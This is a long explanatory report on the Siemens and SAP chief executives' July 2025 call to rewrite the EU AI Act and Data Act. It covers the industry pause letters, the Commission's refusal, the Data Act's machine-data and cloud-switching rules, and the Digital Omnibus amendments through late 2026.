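# The Siemens and SAP chiefs' call to rewrite the EU AI Act and Data Act, July 2025

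## The two laws and the push for delay in July 2025

In July 2025 the heads of two of Germany's largest companies asked the European Union to rewrite its laws on artificial intelligence and data. Roland Busch led Siemens, which makes factory equipment, trains and building systems. Christian Klein led SAP, which sells software that businesses use to manage their accounts, purchasing and personnel. They made the request in a joint interview with the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, reported on 13 July. Ten days earlier, dozens of other European executives had written a letter asking for a two-year pause in one of the laws. Busch had not signed the letter, because he thought it did not go far enough.

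The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems and models according to their risk. The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, governs who may access and use data from connected products and how customers switch between cloud services. Both laws had deadlines within two months of the interview.

### The AI Act and its original timetable

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the draft before passing it. Their additions included a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), a briefing for members of the Parliament, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and GPAI models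 by their capabilities. A system here is the finished software, such as a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it.

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans outright. The original text listed eight, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.

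High-risk systems come next, and a system can enter that class by two routes. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the running of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists older product-safety laws, and AI that works as a safety part of a product under those laws, a lift or a medical device for example, can count as high-risk too. Before selling a high-risk system, as the European Commission summarises the duties, its provider must:

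- assess and reduce its risks
- use good-quality data
- log the system's activity
- document how it works
- inform the organisation that will use it
- arrange human oversight
- reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Chatbots fall into a lighter class, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and AI in video games carry no duties, and the Commission says the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU fall into this group.

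The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to take effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out these stages as follows.

| Original date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; a duty to give staff basic AI knowledge |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III; transparency duties; start of enforcement |
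| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products (Annex I) |

The EU has since moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028, but in July 2025 companies had to plan for the dates in the table.

### The Data Act in outline

A connected machine records operating data such as temperature, pressure, speed and faults. These data usually end up with the manufacturer, which the Data Act calls the data holder. The Act entitles the user, who owns, rents or leases the machine, to obtain the data free of charge and to have the holder pass them on to a third party, such as an independent repair firm. The holder needs the user's agreement to use the machine's non-personal data for itself. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* gives the example of a bulldozer, whose manufacturer would typically be the holder and whose operating company would be the user.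 The Bundesnetzagentur's *Data Act* page lists trains, industrial machinery and production units as connected products, and these are much of what Siemens sells. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) give the legislators' reasoning that connected-product data come from at least two parties, the maker and the user, so general access rules are preferable to an exclusive right for either. The Act's cloud rules affect SAP's business more directly. They oblige providers to let customers move to a competitor without losing data, and they abolish switching charges from 12 January 2027. Most of the Act was to apply from 12 September 2025.

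### Late standards and a late code

The high-risk duties are broad. A provider must arrange human oversight, for instance, but the details of how much and what kind are left to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains why companies want them so much: once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, and the authorities must show that the product breaks the law. Without the standard, the duty still binds, but each company must interpret it and be ready to defend that interpretation.

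The Commission ordered the AI standards in May 2023 for delivery by 30 April 2025, but they were not ready by then. In June 2025 Marcelin and Killmayer noted press reports that the work would run into 2026. They also noted that the Commission's research centre considered it crucial to publish the standards before August 2026, when the high-risk duties would begin. In October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. The companies complaining in July 2025 were right about the delay, since even this accelerated plan would have missed the original August date, and the Commission must still review each standard before the presumption applies to it.

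The GPAI duties had a similar but more immediate gap. Providers of GPAI models have to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The GPAI Code of Practice shows providers how to do this. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), published when the law took effect, said the code was expected to be final by April 2025. The final text came on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

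Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a GPAI model, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few that make the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply, but others must find another way to show it.

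Enforcement was to be phased in. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the duties on new models only from August 2026, and on models already on the market only from August 2027. The office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

These rules mostly did not bind Siemens or SAP where they built on other firms' models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on GPAI models defines the provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that adapts another firm's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power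 used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack said the reason was that many EU businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own, and small changes should not bring the full set of duties.

SAP fits that description for much of what it sells. In answers to customers dated January 2026, SAP said it picks the model best suited to each generative feature and may replace it as new ones enter the market. In October 2024, SAP had added Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral, to the catalogue of models it offers customers. For a model like that, the GPAI duties fall on Mistral, and SAP receives the documentation. The same test applies to Siemens, and either company would be a provider of any general-purpose model it trained and marketed itself. Neither appears on the European Commission's list of the code's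 signatories.

In early July 2025, however, companies could not yet read most of this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out only on 18 July, five days after reports of the Busch and Klein interview. Until then, manufacturers could reasonably fear that merely using a large language model might bring them under rules meant for its developer.

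The high-risk duties affect more of both companies' business, because they apply to the finished system, regardless of who trained the model inside it. SAP (2025) reported that December that it was still sorting its AI features into the Act's risk classes. It had also signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the law early.

### The "clock-stop" letter of 3 July

Calls for a delay had been growing for weeks. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers in early June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 1 July a group of technology founders and investors called for a halt until the law was clear. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reports that they pointed to the missing code of practice and cited Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, in support.

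The letter that Busch declined to sign followed on 3 July. It was organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst and launched at the Paris AI summit that February. The signatories wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues, asking the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act before its key obligations took effect. A clock-stop postpones the date on which duties apply without changing the duties themselves. The request covered the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the GPAI duties due in August 2025, then less than a month away.

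The signatories gave two reasons. The first was that companies could not know what compliance required, because guidelines and standards were still in preparation and the code had not appeared. The second, broader reason was that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" endangered both the growth of European AI companies and the ability of older industries to use AI at the scale that global competition demands. A delay would resolve the first complaint, since the standards would eventually arrive, but it would not by itself fix the overlap between laws.

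The signatories wanted the two-year pause to leave time for "further simplification of the new rules", covering general-purpose AI models, high-risk systems and EU digital law more widely. They mentioned detailed proposals of their own but included none in the letter, and they did not name the Data Act.

Counts of the signatories differ. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) reported 44 chief executives on the day, following the Financial Times, while Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported nearly 50. By July 2026 the initiative's own page listed 58 names, several of them heads of trade associations rather than companies. The list includes Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and Siemens Energy, which is a separate company from Siemens. Neither Siemens nor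 SAP is on it. Two of the AI developers listed, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, signed the code of practice after it came out.

### The Commission's refusal and the letter against delay

The Commission answered within a day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July, and he also ruled out a grace period and a pause. The Reuters article *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025) described the statement as a rebuff to companies and several EU countries.

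Regnier's full answer, in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), was less absolute. He argued that the deadlines were set in a law that Parliament and Council had adopted, and that the Commission's job was to enforce it. Within that limit, he offered talks on when signatories would have to start applying the code (possibly the end of the year), a help desk for companies, and a package of simplifying amendments later in 2025. A reporter then asked about Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who had reportedly told Politico that week that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier replied that the Commission does not write the standards, which "will be ready when they will be ready".

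His legal point was correct, because the Commission cannot suspend a law on its own authority. But the signatories had asked it to propose an amendment, which it can do. The IAPP, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that another spokesperson had kept all options open for the coming package. In November the Commission proposed later dates.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found a delay acceptable but told an IAPP event that a long one could deprive the law of the momentum it needs to work.

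On 9 July, 52 signatories (EDRi, *Open letter*, 2025) wrote to three commissioners to oppose any delay or reopening of the AI Act. They were 43 organisations, including Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Disability Forum, and nine individuals, most of them academics. The text they signed, the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), argues that the Commission's first simplification package that year, on corporate sustainability, had weakened the laws it was supposed to simplify. The signatories feared that even "targeted changes" to the AI Act could weaken it too and leave companies less certain of the law. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

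The signatories also wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the delay in the standards, which it now gave as a reason to stop the clock. That would be a strong reply if true, but they gave no source for it. The nearest reference in their letter is to a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, itself a signatory, which they cited to support a different charge, that companies have too much influence over the drafting. CEN-CENELEC did not assign blame when it announced its emergency measures that October, and it described a committee in which industry, academics and civil society all take part.

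The signatories wanted the Commission to focus on enforcement and to set up the Act's advisory forum, which did not yet exist and would give civil society a formal voice. If the Commission still proposed changes, they asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation first.

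## What Busch and Klein said: rewrite the law or pause it

Busch and Klein spoke to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in German. Their remarks reached English readers mainly through a short Reuters report of 13 July, Revill's (2025) *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations*. It quotes only the word "toxic" and two sentences about data, and paraphrases the rest. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* has the same quotations in the same English words, so it is weak confirmation of the Reuters report. A longer summary, osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, gives more of their reasoning but wrongly calls the interview a commentary.

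### Who said what

Both men wanted a new regulatory framework that would support technical progress instead of hindering it. Most of the reported criticism of the existing laws came from Busch.

He called the AI Act a key reason why Europe is lagging. Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply in July 2025, so any harm it had done by then came mostly from companies preparing for them or holding back because of them.

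Busch also complained that rules overlap and sometimes contradict each other. According to Revill, he said that different regulations contradict one another, whereas osna.fm reports him saying that the AI Act is internally inconsistent and overlaps with existing law. Legislators can fix an inconsistency within the Act by amending it, but where two laws cover the same product, they have to decide which takes precedence. Neither account names any conflicting provisions.

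Busch said the Data Act was "toxic" for developing digital business models. Neither account specifies which provisions he meant.

Klein's reported remarks were mostly about infrastructure. He warned against copying the United States by putting money only into data centres. According to osna.fm, he saw the logic of Stargate, the American programme to build computing capacity for large language models, but said SAP had not seen any customer's AI project held up by a lack of data-centre capacity.

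Busch wanted Europe to reform its data rules before it invested heavily in data centres. (Revill attributes this demand to both men, osna.fm to Busch alone.) He told the newspaper that Europe was sitting on "a treasure trove of data" that it could not yet use, and that it lacked "the release of resources", by which he evidently meant the data, rather than access to computing capacity. A week later, he said on Bloomberg television that German companies large and small had "a massive amount of data" and that the country must put it to use (Gallu and Crook, 2025, *Siemens CEO says Germany has big industrial data set for AI push*).

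Busch and Klein jointly called for new rules, but only Busch attacked the two Acts by name, and the decision about the letter was also his.

### Which letter Busch declined

Revill wrote that several companies, including Alphabet and Meta, had recently asked Brussels to postpone the rules, and that Busch had declined to sign "their letter". This does not match the EU AI Champions Initiative's letter of 3 July, which neither Alphabet nor Meta signed.

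The two American companies had taken part in a different appeal through a trade association. On 26 June CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, called for a pause in the AI Act. Mukherjee and Foo, reporting for Reuters, quoted the group's senior vice-president, Daniel Friedlaender, as saying that "we need a pause to get the Act right". MLex's *Tech industry group calls for pausing the EU AI Act's rules* (2025) lists the appeal as an official statement to the heads of state and government who were meeting in Brussels that day. CCIA wanted them to instruct the Commission to pause the law. The head of Siemens could not have signed this appeal, because an association issues such a statement in its own name.

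Reuters' coverage suggests how the two appeals came to be reported as one. On 3 July, Mukherjee's *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) accurately reported that "groups representing" big American companies such as Alphabet and Meta, along with European companies such as Mistral and ASML, had urged a delay. A day later, Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025) left out the groups and attributed the request to Alphabet and Meta themselves. By 13 July, the coverage attributed a letter to the American companies and no longer mentioned the European ones.

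The Champions letter fits the rest of the description well. Individual executives signed it, it went to the Commission, and it appeared ten days before reports of the interview. Busch was an obvious person to ask. Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025) names Siemens, SAP and Siemens Energy among the initiative's supporters at its launch in February, and Techzine reported at the time that SAP and Siemens were taking part. There is no sign that Alphabet and Meta circulated a letter of their own, though they may have done so without it becoming public. Busch almost certainly turned down the Champions letter. If so, he was disagreeing with the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz over how much to demand, not distancing himself from American technology firms.

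Some newspapers made the opposite mistake and counted Siemens among the signatories. China Daily listed it beside Lufthansa and Mistral. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* correctly identified the signatory as Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy.

Klein did not sign the letter either, and no report gives his reason. His absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because many companies that backed the initiative at its launch, including Deutsche Telekom, Infineon, Spotify and Volkswagen, did not sign.

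### What a pause changes and what a rewrite changes

A duty in a law like the AI Act specifies who must act, what they must do, and from what date. A pause changes only the date. Under the two-year pause that the Champions signatories wanted, a company selling software that sorts job applications would have had until August 2028 to comply. It would then have had the same duties to assess risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight.

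A rewrite changes who must act or what they must do. For example, a year after the interview, Siemens (2026) responded to the Commission's plans to amend the Data Act with a position paper asking the EU to repeal the manufacturer's duty to hand over the product data it collects, and to let businesses settle the matter by contract. It also wanted industrial software sold as an online service to be exempt from the rules on switching cloud providers. A pause would only delay these requirements.

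Pausing the law by moving a date requires an amendment, just as rewriting its duties does. Parliament and Council can do either alone, or both in the same amendment. On 9 July, civil-society groups distinguished between the two and opposed both in an open joint letter to the Commission "against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act".

Busch, who had declined to sign the letter, objected that a pause alone would achieve nothing. According to osna.fm, he saw no point in halting the process only to introduce a stricter version of the same law later, and he wanted substantive revisions in the meantime.

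Busch was right about overlapping laws, which a delay could not fix. But a pause by itself was worth having for companies that objected to the missing standards, and his reported argument does not address their complaint.

It is also unfair to the Champions letter, whose signatories wanted the two-year pause partly so that the rules could be simplified. Friedlaender's phrase about getting the Act right suggests the same aim. Busch wanted the revisions to happen "in the interim", which implies that something would be put on hold. The two sides were therefore close on whether to pause the rules or rewrite them.

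They differed more in what they were willing to leave vague. The EU AI Champions Initiative letter specifies a two-year delay but describes the simplification only in general terms. If the Commission had granted the delay and then simplified little, the signatories would still have had their one precise request met, while Busch would have had the outcome he warned about.

The letter also differed in tone. Its signatories welcomed the Commission's plan for AI and its promise to simplify, and they accepted that AI must "of course" be subject to practical regulation, whereas Busch and Klein called for a new framework. The letter mentions "broader digital regulations" in passing, while Busch condemned the Data Act specifically.

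### The August letter on the Data Act

Three weeks after the interview, both men signed a letter asking for the Data Act to be postponed by two years and revised. The letter, dated 4 August 2025, came from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association in Brussels. CADE's *European Commission confirms no delay to Data Act* names SAP, Siemens and Schneider Electric among those behind the request, together with eight national lobby associations.

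DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a paper on the Commission's coming reform package, had already proposed changes in June, before the interview, to repair what it called the Data Act's "fundamental flaws". It urged an immediate postponement of at least a year while the EU discussed them. One reason for the urgency, the association argued, was that from September manufacturers could lose the right to process their products' data unless they first amended their existing contracts with business and private users. By August, the proposed postponement had grown to two years.

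The request Busch signed therefore combined a two-year delay with changes to the rules, as did the one he had turned down a month earlier. He did not contradict himself, because the request he signed concerned a different law and explicitly included revising it. But his signature means the interview can't be read as a rejection of pauses in general. His position in the summer of 2025 is better described as wanting a rewrite, plus a pause where the old duties would otherwise take effect before it.

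On 4 August the Data Act's main duties were less than six weeks away, and no one could have negotiated a new version of the Act in that time. Without a postponement, manufacturers would have had to renegotiate contracts and build systems for handing over data to meet rules that they hoped the EU would soon withdraw. The AI Act's high-risk duties were still a year off, so a pause there was easier to dismiss as irrelevant. The Commission refused the request for a postponement, and CADE reports that the Commission confirmed the Data Act would take effect on 12 September as planned.

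In April 2026, Busch returned to criticising the content of the laws, saying at the Hannover trade fair that both Acts "miss the mark". The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), which carried the interview, reports that most of the €1 billion Siemens was investing in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, and that the company would favour the United States and China for AI investment if the EU did not change its rules. This is firmer than anything in the reports of the July interview because it attaches a sum of money to the complaint. Siemens had an interest in the outcome, however, and the EU was still negotiating the amendments when Busch spoke.

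Later that spring Busch and Klein signed an open letter with the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral and Nokia. According to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*, the seven wanted digital rules to be radically simplified and to work as flexible guardrails, and they wanted companies to be able to develop industrial AI without overlapping requirements. Airbus, ASML and Mistral had all signed the Champions letter the year before. Despite their differences with Busch in July 2025, they signed the same text as him once the EU had proposed an amendment.

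Busch's most recent argument also bears on the choice between a pause and a rewrite, though he may not have intended it to. In August 2026 he told Welt am Sonntag that a law such as the AI Act or the Data Act takes perhaps two years to pass, and that AI models may have gone through six or eight generations by then. trend's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) reports the remark as a warning against slowing AI down by regulation. The AI Act took even longer, more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force.

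But a full rewrite has to go through the same procedure. If the EU had started one on the day of the interview and kept to Busch's two years, it would have finished in July 2027, eleven months after the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies would have spent those months complying with the version he wanted to replace. A narrower amendment can go faster, but the first one to the AI Act still took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which came only six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

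## Who may use machine data: the argument over the Data Act

Busch called the Data Act toxic. *The Data Act*, Siemens' position paper of 22 June 2026, objects that manufacturers must hand machine data to their customers, need the customers' agreement to use the data themselves, and can rarely refuse a request on trade-secret grounds. It also objects to the rules that require cloud providers to let customers leave.

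### A packaging machine under the Data Act

Suppose a German manufacturer sells a packaging machine to a snack factory. Its sensors record the temperature of the sealing bars, the tension of the film and every stoppage, and the machine sends these readings to the manufacturer's server. Under the Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), the manufacturer is the data holder and the factory is the user.

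Article 4(1) lets the factory ask for the readings. The manufacturer must supply them free of charge, without undue delay, in the same quality as its own and, where relevant and technically feasible, in real time. Article 3(1) also requires machines placed on the market after 12 September 2026 to be designed so that the user can get at the data by default, directly from the machine where feasible. The factory is entitled to the readings and whatever it needs to interpret them, but not to what the manufacturer works out through its own further analysis, such as a forecast of when a sealing bar will fail.

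Under Article 5, the factory can also have the manufacturer send the readings to someone else, such as an independent maintenance firm. The factory pays nothing for this, but the manufacturer can charge the maintenance firm reasonable compensation. The firm may use the readings to compete with the manufacturer for repair work, but neither it nor the factory may use them to develop a rival packaging machine.

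The Data Act limits what a manufacturer may do with readings from the machines it built. Article 4(13) allows it to use non-personal data only under a contract with the user. To use readings from 300 factories to train a model that predicts stoppages, it needs the agreement of all 300. Even then, it may not use the readings to learn about a factory's finances or production methods in a way that could harm the factory commercially. Article 4(14) bars it from passing the readings to third parties, except to fulfil its contract with the factory.

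Now suppose the readings reveal how the manufacturer times its sealing bars, which its competitors do not know. The Act does not exempt trade secrets from sharing. Under Article 4(6), the manufacturer must identify the secret and agree safeguards with the factory, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict limits on access. If they cannot agree, or the factory breaks the agreement, Article 4(7) lets the manufacturer withhold the data. If the manufacturer considers the safeguards in place inadequate, it can refuse only under Article 4(8), in exceptional circumstances and case by case, and must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. Either way, it must give written reasons and notify a national authority.

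Chapter VI sets separate rules for cloud services. If the factory runs its purchasing on an online service like those SAP sells, Article 25 requires a contract that lets it leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it justifies the delay, and the customer can extend the period once. These extensions already address DIGITALEUROPE's objection that large customers often cannot migrate within 30 days. The harder problem for a software company is that a customer who signed up for five years may leave after one. The switching charges that the Act abolishes do not include penalties for ending a contract early, but the Act sets no clear rule on how high those penalties may be.

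### What Siemens and SAP want instead

Siemens argues that the law solves no real problem for business customers, because they and their suppliers already settle access to data by contract. It says a consumer may have little power against a dominant provider, but a factory buying machinery can negotiate. This is plausible for a car maker ordering a production line, but less plausible for a small snack company buying one machine. Siemens presents no evidence on how such small customers fare.

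The Act leaves contracts in place but changes what happens when the factory and the manufacturer fail to agree. The factory still gets its readings, and the manufacturer may not use them. If contracts alone decided the matter, the manufacturer would keep the readings, because they are on its server, and the factory would have to bargain for them.

Siemens argues that forced transfer can permanently destroy trade secrets, since no court can make a competitor forget what it has learned. The ban on using the data to develop a rival machine offers limited protection, because a manufacturer would struggle to prove that a competitor had done so. Siemens calls the conditions for refusing to share data "practically impossible", citing, for example, the need to prove severe economic damage. That overstates the difficulty, because a manufacturer that cannot agree safeguards with the factory may withhold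 the data without proving any damage. DIGITALEUROPE makes the same mistake when it says that withholding and refusal both require the manufacturer to show serious economic harm. The objection is stronger where the factory accepts every safeguard, since the manufacturer must then disclose the secret or meet the stricter test for refusal.

The third argument is that if European manufacturers must negotiate for data customer by customer, some customers will refuse and leave gaps in the data used to train AI, while competitors outside the EU use machine data freely. The claim about refusals and gaps is right. Siemens also has a point when it says that the Act treats machine data more strictly than personal data. EU data protection law lets a company process some personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, but Article 4(13) requires a contract. Legal scholars want changes too,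 and the European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* lists replacing Article 4(13) and (14) among the most urgent revisions.

The comparison with foreign competitors is weaker. The Act applies to any connected product sold in the EU, wherever its maker is based, so a Chinese manufacturer selling to the same snack factory needs the same agreement. The Act also does not restrict what a German manufacturer does with readings from a customer's factory in Ohio. European companies are at a disadvantage only insofar as a larger share of their machines is in Europe.

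Siemens' main demand is that the sharing rules in Chapter II "not apply in business-to-business relations". The snack factory would then lose its right to receive the readings and to have them sent to a maintenance firm. The paper's annex also contains amendments to individual articles. Access would be on fair and reasonable terms instead of free, data that could reveal a trade secret would be exempt unless both sides agreed on protection, and the manufacturer could pass non-personal data to third parties for commercial purposes. On cloud services, Siemens asks in the paper's summary for an exemption for industrial software, but the annex would remove all business customers from the switching rules, which would leave little of those rules.

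SAP has stated its position much more briefly, in the German parliament's lobby register. The entry of 17 February 2025, *Data Act der Europäischen Union* (2025), asks for the Act to be suspended, revised or abolished. The March 2026 version, *Data Act der Europäischen Union* (2026), asks only for revision or clarification. Both describe the Act as over-regulation that puts Germany and the EU at a competitive disadvantage, and both single out cloud switching and data sharing between businesses. SAP replaced the February version after a day, so it may have softened the wording before the Act began to apply in September 2025.

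### The case for the customer's access

Without the Act, a factory may be unable to see the fault history of a machine it owns. Only the manufacturer's technicians can then diagnose a stoppage properly, and the factory has to pay what they charge. An independent firm might do the work for less but cannot compete without that data.

On 12 September 2025, the day the Act's main duties began to apply, a group of European business associations asked the Commission to enforce it in full. In their *Joint Statement* (2025), published by FIA Region I, a federation of motoring organisations, they argued that smaller companies need the right to take data to third parties, protection from unfair contract terms, and a way out of cloud services that lock them in. They warned that "vague references to trade secrets" could shut these companies out of data sharing. They accepted that the Act could burden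 small firms, and asked for practical guidance and model contracts.

The associations blamed "Big Tech industry groups" for the pressure to weaken the Act, although Siemens and SAP, which are European, had been among its most prominent critics. The associations also gave no figures on how many companies lack access to their machines' data. The official evidence was also thin. In one of the studies behind the Commission's impact assessment, quoted by DIGITALEUROPE, the consultancy Deloitte admitted that it had too few cases to quantify the barriers properly.

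DIGITALEUROPE's *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification* (2026), a June letter from industry associations, cites the Commission's 2022 estimates of €235 million a year in compliance costs and €410 million in one-off costs for manufacturers. These sums are modest when spread across a continent's manufacturers, but they predate the Act's final text and do not include the loss Siemens fears most, that of a trade secret to a competitor. Siemens also expects high running costs in trains and buildings with thousands of sensors, because it would have to check each signal for personal data and secure access. It predicts that manufacturers will respond by installing fewer sensors, but gives no example of one that has.

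Both sides say they want to unlock data, but they mean different things by it. When Busch spoke of a treasure trove that Europe could not use, he meant data that manufacturers like Siemens could use for new products and AI models. The associations call the Act a way to "unlock access", meaning that customers and the firms they choose can get data that manufacturers already hold. If business customers were taken out of the Act, the manufacturer could use the snack factory's readings, but the factory would lose the access that the Act gives it.

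### Data before data centres

Klein said that no SAP customer's AI project had stalled for lack of data-centre capacity. This is useful evidence about running AI. A company that adds an AI feature to its purchasing software sends requests to a model that someone else has already trained, and SAP would probably hear about it if a shortage stopped the project. But the remark does not show that Europe has enough capacity of its own, because much of what SAP's customers use may belong to American cloud companies or be outside Europe.

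Klein's stalled projects provide very little evidence about training large models. Training takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and companies do not buy SAP's software to do it. A European AI developer that could not get enough chips would not be counted among the stalled projects, because it would not have had an SAP project.

For industrial AI, Busch had better grounds for wanting to reform the data rules first. A model that predicts stoppages in packaging machines can be small, and it needs records of rare faults above all. A particular fault may occur only twice a year in one factory, so whoever can pool records from hundreds of factories has a large advantage. The manufacturer is well placed to do this, which is why the contract requirement matters to Siemens. The Act also helps others build such a pool. If its customers agree, a maintenance firm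 can combine readings from several makes of machine, including makes whose manufacturers would never share data with each other.

But the Data Act can hardly have been the main reason Europe's data lay unused in July 2025, because its main duties did not yet apply. Busch's complaint is also hard to reconcile with his company's later paper, which maintains that businesses had already organised data sharing efficiently by contract. If they had, much of the data should have been in use. Some companies may have held back because they saw the law coming, but it is at least as likely that customers did not want to share, or that different machines recorded the same fault in incompatible ways. Repealing the Act would not fix incompatible records, and it would help with unwilling customers only by weakening their right to refuse. Siemens names no model that it failed to train because customers withheld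 permission.

### From the 2023 letter to the stalled amendment

In May 2023, while Parliament and Council were negotiating the final text of the Data Act, Busch and Klein signed a letter urging the Commission to "pause and rethink" it. According to Fortune, the signatories warned of lasting damage to some of Europe's most successful companies and wanted a right to refuse data requests that put trade secrets, cybersecurity, health or safety at risk. Klein separately defended fixed-term cloud contracts. The Commission replied that companies must not use trade secrets as an excuse to withhold data.

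The final Act contained narrow versions of what the signatories had asked for. One was the trade-secret refusal. Another, Article 4(2), lets the two sides restrict sharing by contract where sharing could undermine a product's security requirements and seriously endanger people. The Act began to apply on schedule in September 2025, despite the letter both men had signed the month before.

The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks them in the text of the law. The Commission kept the duty to share data with business customers but added a second ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets: a high risk that they would reach companies subject to weaker legal protection outside the EU. The packaging-machine manufacturer could use this ground if, for instance,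 the maintenance firm had a parent company in a country with weaker protection. This was far too little for Siemens, since a European competitor can do just as much damage with a secret.

The proposal did more to meet Klein's old demand. It would expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending fixed-term contracts early, except in contracts for basic computing infrastructure. It would also exempt most customised cloud services from the switching rules if the customer had signed by 12 September 2025. Siemens wants that exemption to cover new contracts too.

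Member states then spent months arguing about trade secrets. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note of 1 June, calls the 2023 Data Act a "delicate balance" between protecting secrets and supplying enough good data for AI and research. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria among the governments wanting stronger protection. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Czechia objected that a June draft made the exemptions so widely available that they undermined the Act's main principles.

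A draft described in Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains the Czech concern. It dropped the words "exceptional circumstances" and required a manufacturer to show only that serious damage was likely, not highly likely. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech IT industry association, reports that the Council had planned to settle its position at the end of June but took the item off the agenda after a German-led group of states that included Czechia asked for more time.

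The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German government's main criticism, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. The Council therefore probably did not accept Siemens' demand to take business customers out of the sharing rules, since Germany's objection would make little sense if it had.

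Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament has a position, which it had planned to adopt by February 2027. Its committees' joint draft of June 2026 moved away from what Siemens wanted. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the draft added provisions on oversight of the Data Act. On 7 December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. The AI half of the package had been law since July, but the Data Act's rules on machine data had not changed since 2023.

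## Regulating industrial AI twice: the argument over the AI Act

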